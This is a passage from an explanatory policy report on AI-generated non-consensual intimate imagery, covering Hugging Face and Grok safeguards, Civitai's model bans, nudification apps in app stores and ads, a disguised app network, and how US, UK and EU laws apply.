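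The company's technical objection is partly convincing. Users write Spaces however they like, so no single filter would fit them all. But a host can test a Space as a user would, by sending it a synthetic photo and checking the output. A week after the audit was published, the researchers announced that they had built a prototype that does this and had run it on Hugging Face. The project page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), reports that the prototype automatically found Spaces capable of producing NCII. Hugging Face could start by testing the most popular image editors, then suspend those that fail or require them to add a checker.

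In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and said it would keep the platform open (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia makes the chips that such tests run on, so a lack of computing power would be a weak reason not to run them.

### A closed service that did not use its control

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, is a closed service. xAI receives the photos and requests, and can check each picture before the user gets it. To avoid these controls, users would have to find another tool. Yet in late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor on a large scale to sexualize photos of others. At the peak, it produced 7,751 sexualized images in an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

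Their own data from the month before had given little warning. On Reddit, the ratio of sexual to other content from xAI's video generator was only 0.58, far below Wan's, even though xAI deliberately allowed some sexual content. That measurement covered videos, not edited photos, and reflected how people used the product at the time, which changed within weeks.

xAI later said that it had added safeguards against explicit images of people who had not consented. Months after that pledge, sexualized deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's website. They disappeared after reporters asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Hugging Face had also removed models after a news site sent it the links. Both companies could act, but often waited until someone else had found the material.

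OpenAI used similar powers over DALL-E 2 from the start. But an owner that has neglected its safeguards can still correct a closed service for every user at once.

### Whether restraint is pointless once alternatives exist

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a careful company loses users and prevents nothing. According to this argument, if Civitai deletes an adapter, someone can get it from Hugging Face, and if one developer removes sexual content from its training data, users can choose a model whose developer did not.

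They reply that safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone, because casual offenders may give up if the easiest tool disappears. They compare this with online piracy, where determined people can always find a free copy of a film. Yet one study they cite found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B, the collection of web pictures used to train the first Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use them. This example supports both sides, because it shows why a developer should be careful before a release and how little a later correction can do about copies already in use.

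Civitai's ban offers some evidence for the harm-reduction argument, because the deleted models seem to have become harder to get. 404 Media found copies of about one in ten elsewhere, and finding those required an index that most people had never heard of. The fraction is rough, because both counts are minimums and other copies may exist where nobody has looked. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the files could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. Transformer found the index easy to use, so the ban did little to stop people who knew about the index.

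Counts of files also leave out people who switched to another method. Someone who would once have downloaded an adapter can now upload a photo to an image-editing Space. Nobody has measured how many abusive images people made before and after the ban, so the supply of adapters may have shrunk while the number of images did not.

The comparison with piracy also has a weakness. The study measured legal sales, and someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but NCII has no legal version. It is unknown what a discouraged user does instead. One successful attempt can harm the person in the picture, so an obstacle that only delays a user may not help the victim at all.

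The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument is much stronger for files that people already have than for files nobody has made yet. An archive of adapters from before May 2025 becomes less useful as people move to newer generators that those adapters don't work with. Someone then has to make new ones, and the makers can no longer offer models of real people to Civitai's large audience. They can still upload them to Hugging Face, as the adapters of politicians there show, so the long-term effect of Civitai's ban depends partly on whether Hugging Face enforces its own rules.

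## Controls through app stores, advertising and law

Running a pipeline at home takes a suitable computer and some patience. The operator of an app or website chooses and connects the parts once for all customers and runs the models on its own servers, so users only need to upload a photo. *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that many of these apps are just wrappers around open-source research code.

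Unlike someone who runs a model at home, a business has to let strangers find it, so it depends on app stores, search engines, advertising networks and web hosts.

### How users find the apps

App stores are often the main route to nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. In spring 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, searched Apple's and Google's stores for apps that can undress people in photos. The apps it found had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to its report *Dangerous by Design*. The stores had rated 31 of them suitable for minors, and the stores' search functions suggested queries that led to more such apps. The download figure includes people who installed the apps for other purposes, so it doesn't measure abuse.

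Many of the apps have another purpose. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand, and 109 could make non-consensual nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 refused only some attempts. A store can't identify the unsafe apps from their descriptions, which present them as a way to make friends laugh, but it could run the same test before approving an app.

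Websites that offer deepfake harassment tools reach users through search engines and social media. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, examined 31 of these sites and found that they received a combined 21 million visits a month. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that simple searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one such tool in the first 20 results. On Bing, a tool was the first result for all three search terms. The institute also counted 410,592 online mentions of the tools over five years, more than 70% of them on X, but many came from bots, so the count reflects promotion more than demand.

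Graphika's earlier figure of 24 million was for unique visitors to a different list of sites, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the audience has grown or shrunk.

Advertising can bring in more traffic than search. One nudify site got 90% of its traffic from Instagram ads, according to 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic*. Its operator bought the ads through Facebook pages with AI-generated profile pictures, each promoting a new web address. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project traced about 7,600 ads for such apps to one Beijing agency, one of Meta's few advertising partners in China (Purnell, 2026, *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says*). This should make enforcement easier, since Meta could press one partner instead of pursuing thousands of accounts.

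The market for web hosting and similar services is also fairly concentrated. Farid, Nightingale and Morgan studied 88 sites that publish AI-generated NCII and found five dominant infrastructure providers: Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton's email service. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) reports that Google said it could not investigate without the specific domains. These firms sell ordinary services, such as domain registration and email, and a site that loses one supplier can usually find another. Removal from Apple's store is harder to work around, because most iPhone owners get apps only there.

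### Apps that hid a second function

In November 2026, WIRED reported on more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday services, such as language tutors, workout coaches and pet-portrait makers. Under certain conditions, they opened a generator that put people from uploaded photos into sexual scenes, some of them violent. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) and *Nudify Apps Network* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarize the investigation.

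The researchers found the network by following links from thousands of explicit video ads on Facebook and Instagram to its apps. Paul Bouchaud, who also worked on the Hugging Face audit, then analysed the domain registrations. The first apps appeared in late 2025, and at one point the network was registering about 30 new app websites a week. A researcher at the security firm Infoblox identified almost 500 linked domains.

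After installation, each app sent a server data, including how the user had arrived. The server's reply determined whether the user saw the advertised function or the hidden one. Clicking on one of the explicit ads seems to have been one trigger for the hidden function, though the researchers did not identify all of them. A reviewer who opened the app directly from the store would probably have seen only pet portraits.

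Apple said the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the website from which the apps load their content. Either way, the generator was on a server outside Apple's control. Store review, like a test of a base model, doesn't cover what someone adds afterwards. A store could partly fix this by rechecking apps after approval and by following the ads that lead customers to them.

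Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED asked about them, and Google had already removed most of those in its store. Meta reported action against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Meta had the clearest evidence of the three companies because the ads themselves were explicit, but apparently it still has difficulty detecting them or doesn't give this enough priority. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that Meta failed to detect 332 ads containing CSAM in 2026, most of them for AI apps.

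Banning an advertiser by name evidently does little when it can return under another name. Meta says that in 2025 it banned the company behind the network from advertising. Yet Bouchaud linked tens of thousands of explicit ads from 2026 to the same network, which he said had placed them under fake payer names. Similar ads and apps were still appearing as WIRED finished its reporting.

The network was also small compared with the apps that were less carefully hidden. In September 2026, Google Play carried 27 of its apps, with a little over 350,000 downloads in total. That is less than a thousandth of the 483 million downloads in the earlier survey, although the hidden apps were newer and their users were more likely to have downloaded them for the sexual function.

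### What the laws cover

Governments can require these companies to act, or punish the people who make and share the images. Existing laws apply at different steps:

| Step | Example | Whom it reaches | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or requesting an image | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, England and Wales | The person who makes or requests it | February 2026 |
| Sharing an image | Take It Down Act, United States | The person who publishes it | May 2025 |
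| Failing to remove an image | Take It Down Act, United States | Platforms that carry users' posts | May 2026 |
| Supplying or using a tool | AI Act, European Union | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |

The American law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law does not prohibit making an image without publishing it, and it does not apply to base models or adapters, since neither is an image. Hugging Face might have to remove a sample image from an adapter's page under this law but could leave the adapter online.

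The British offence covers intimate images of adults made with any software, so it applies even to someone who runs a pipeline at home and shows the result to nobody. In practice, the police must first learn about the image, usually because the maker shared it or someone found it on a device. Like the American law, the offence does not apply to the suppliers of tools.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, also contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for CSAM. Its definition of a generator included electronic information, which would seem to cover an adapter file. The offence would not cover a general base model, because its developer did not make it to produce CSAM.

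### How far the EU ban reaches

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to revise the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification tools. The following month, users of X began sexualizing photos with Grok on a large scale. National governments added a ban to their negotiating position in March 2026 and the European Parliament added its own, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The resulting ban, part of Regulation 2026/1744, has one prohibition covering CSAM and another covering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

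Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions under which a provider breaks the law. Let $I$ mean that making such material is the system's intended purpose. Let $F$ mean that it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". Let $S$ mean that the system has adequate safeguards. The law prohibits the system if

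$$I \ \text{ or } \ (F \text{ and not } S)$$

A nudification app meets condition $I$, however its developer describes it in the store. A general face-swapping or photo-editing app usually doesn't, but if a user can get a nude image by uploading a photo and typing a sentence, the app meets $F$ and needs safeguards. The same is true of most of the image-editing Spaces that undressed a synthetic person in the Hugging Face audit.

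For an open base model, the outcome depends on whether attaching an adapter is a "significant technical modification". An adapter changes billions of weights at once, which suggests that it is, but a user can download and attach one in a few minutes without any training. If attaching an adapter isn't significant, a developer whose model has many sexual adapters online would need adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must also let the provider correct reported misuse, but a developer can't correct copies that users have already downloaded. If it is significant, the developer of a base model that can't make such images by itself is probably not in breach.

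It is also uncertain whether the ban covers models themselves, because it applies to AI systems. Under the AI Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, the ban might not cover a file of weights or an adapter, but it would cover a website that lets people use one. Releasing a system for free is no defence in itself, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices.

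A company that runs a generator for paying customers is clearly its provider, but it is unclear whether a site that only stores other people's files is the provider of anything. Hugging Face's Spaces are in between, because users write them and Hugging Face runs them. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines about how the bans apply, and it would help if the final version settled these questions.

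The EU ban on AI nudification apps also applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. Its wording is therefore narrower than Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, which says the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. A teenager who undresses a classmate's photo at home would probably fall under national criminal law instead.

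One exception to the ban may allow some face swaps. Altering a picture does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of anyone's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. Legislators presumably meant to allow harmless retouching, but putting Ana's face on a performer in an existing explicit picture also exposes nothing new. A court could still treat the result as a newly generated image of Ana, which seems the better reading given the ban's purpose.

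### Narrow and broad bans

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue for interpreting the ban broadly, so that it covers the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" pages, which show a person's photos and biography beside a link to a nudifying app. They would also make app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars check whom they serve. Their main reason is that the strongest duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the abuse is on small sites, often outside Europe. Banning only finished apps would leave another gap, because an operator can replace a banned app within days as long as the components remain available.

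A broad ban would also restrict lawful uses of the same components. Qiwei and colleagues warn against tools that suppress legitimate expression, and point out that AI-generated nudity can be a person's own artistic work. The EU ban allows pictures made with explicit consent, but software can't detect consent, so a cautious provider will block all sexual pictures of real people, including those that adult performers want to make of themselves. Critics of the Take It Down Act similarly worry that platforms will delete lawful speech because they have only 48 hours to decide.

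Pornography performers can also be victims, because a face swap puts someone else's face on their bodies. 404 Media has argued that lawmakers tend to forget them. The EU ban protects an "identifiable" person, and a performer may no longer be identifiable once someone has replaced her face.

Broad bans could also hamper safety research. The EU prohibition on systems that generate CSAM makes an exception only where national law provides a defence, so laboratories could be allowed to test a model's safeguards directly in some countries but not in others. In countries without such a defence, they would have to use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did.

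The EU's test works well for hosted services and finished apps, where a provider can add a safety checker that users can't remove. It works poorly for open base models because no known safeguard reliably survives deliberate fine-tuning. For these, it makes more sense to prohibit adapters and models made for abuse, as the British bill did for CSAM. Such a rule would cover an adapter whose maker advertises it for sexual pictures of a politician, but not illustrators' style adapters. It would still miss general-purpose components such as face swappers, which some pipelines mainly rely on.

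### Enforcement so far

After the audit, Senator Hassan gave Hugging Face until 20 August 2026 to say how many Spaces it had identified as capable of making NCII and how many it had removed. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, she also asked how responsibility is divided between Hugging Face, the writer of a Space, the developer of the underlying model and any outside service, a question the EU ban also leaves open. Loupia reports that the two national bodies in the French referral were Pharos, the police unit that handles reports of illegal online content, and Arcom, the media regulator. A letter or a referral can start an investigation, but neither is a finding that the company broke the law.

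American authorities have gone further against sites that publish the images. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that carried forged nudes of famous women (TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). Seizing a domain takes a site offline at that address but doesn't remove copies held elsewhere or stored by search engines. More than a month after one prolific site was seized, Shultz (2026) could still find 47 records from it through Google (*Who Gets Deepfaked?*).

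On the day the EU ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they assess the risk from nudification apps and keep users from downloading them. This may achieve more than pursuing the operators, because Apple, Google and Meta are easy to find and have much more to lose. The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. An operator with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000, and an anonymous one abroad may never pay.

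### Removals and the amount of abuse

Apple removed at least 28 nudification apps in January 2026, but such apps were appearing in its store's search ads in April, according to AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*. Apple then removed another 15 and Google removed seven (IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*). The hidden network followed in the autumn. Each removal made particular apps harder to get, but these counts don't measure how many users gave up, switched to another app or kept using a website. More removals can mean better enforcement or more apps to remove.

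The disguises are weak evidence that enforcement has some effect, because an operator would not bother to hide a generator if it could offer one openly. An operator that hides its generator also loses customers who would have found the app through a store search, but tens of thousands of ads can make up for much of that loss.

A better measure would be how many people appear in such images before and after a law or a ban. Shultz and colleagues come closest to this. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including one in six of the women. Only eight of them, all women, had manipulated sexual pictures online at the time. For 22 members the searches found gateway pages, and many other results were leftover search records. Repeating this search after the EU ban has been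 in force for a year could show a change in what is published, but not in what people make and keep to themselves.

Shultz also searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men. Members in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes were no less exposed than other members. He takes this as a sign of poor enforcement, but the comparison covers only one point in time. Countries with a bigger problem may have passed laws first, some of the images may be older than the laws, and a national law has little effect on a site in another country. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the same counts from before the laws took effect.
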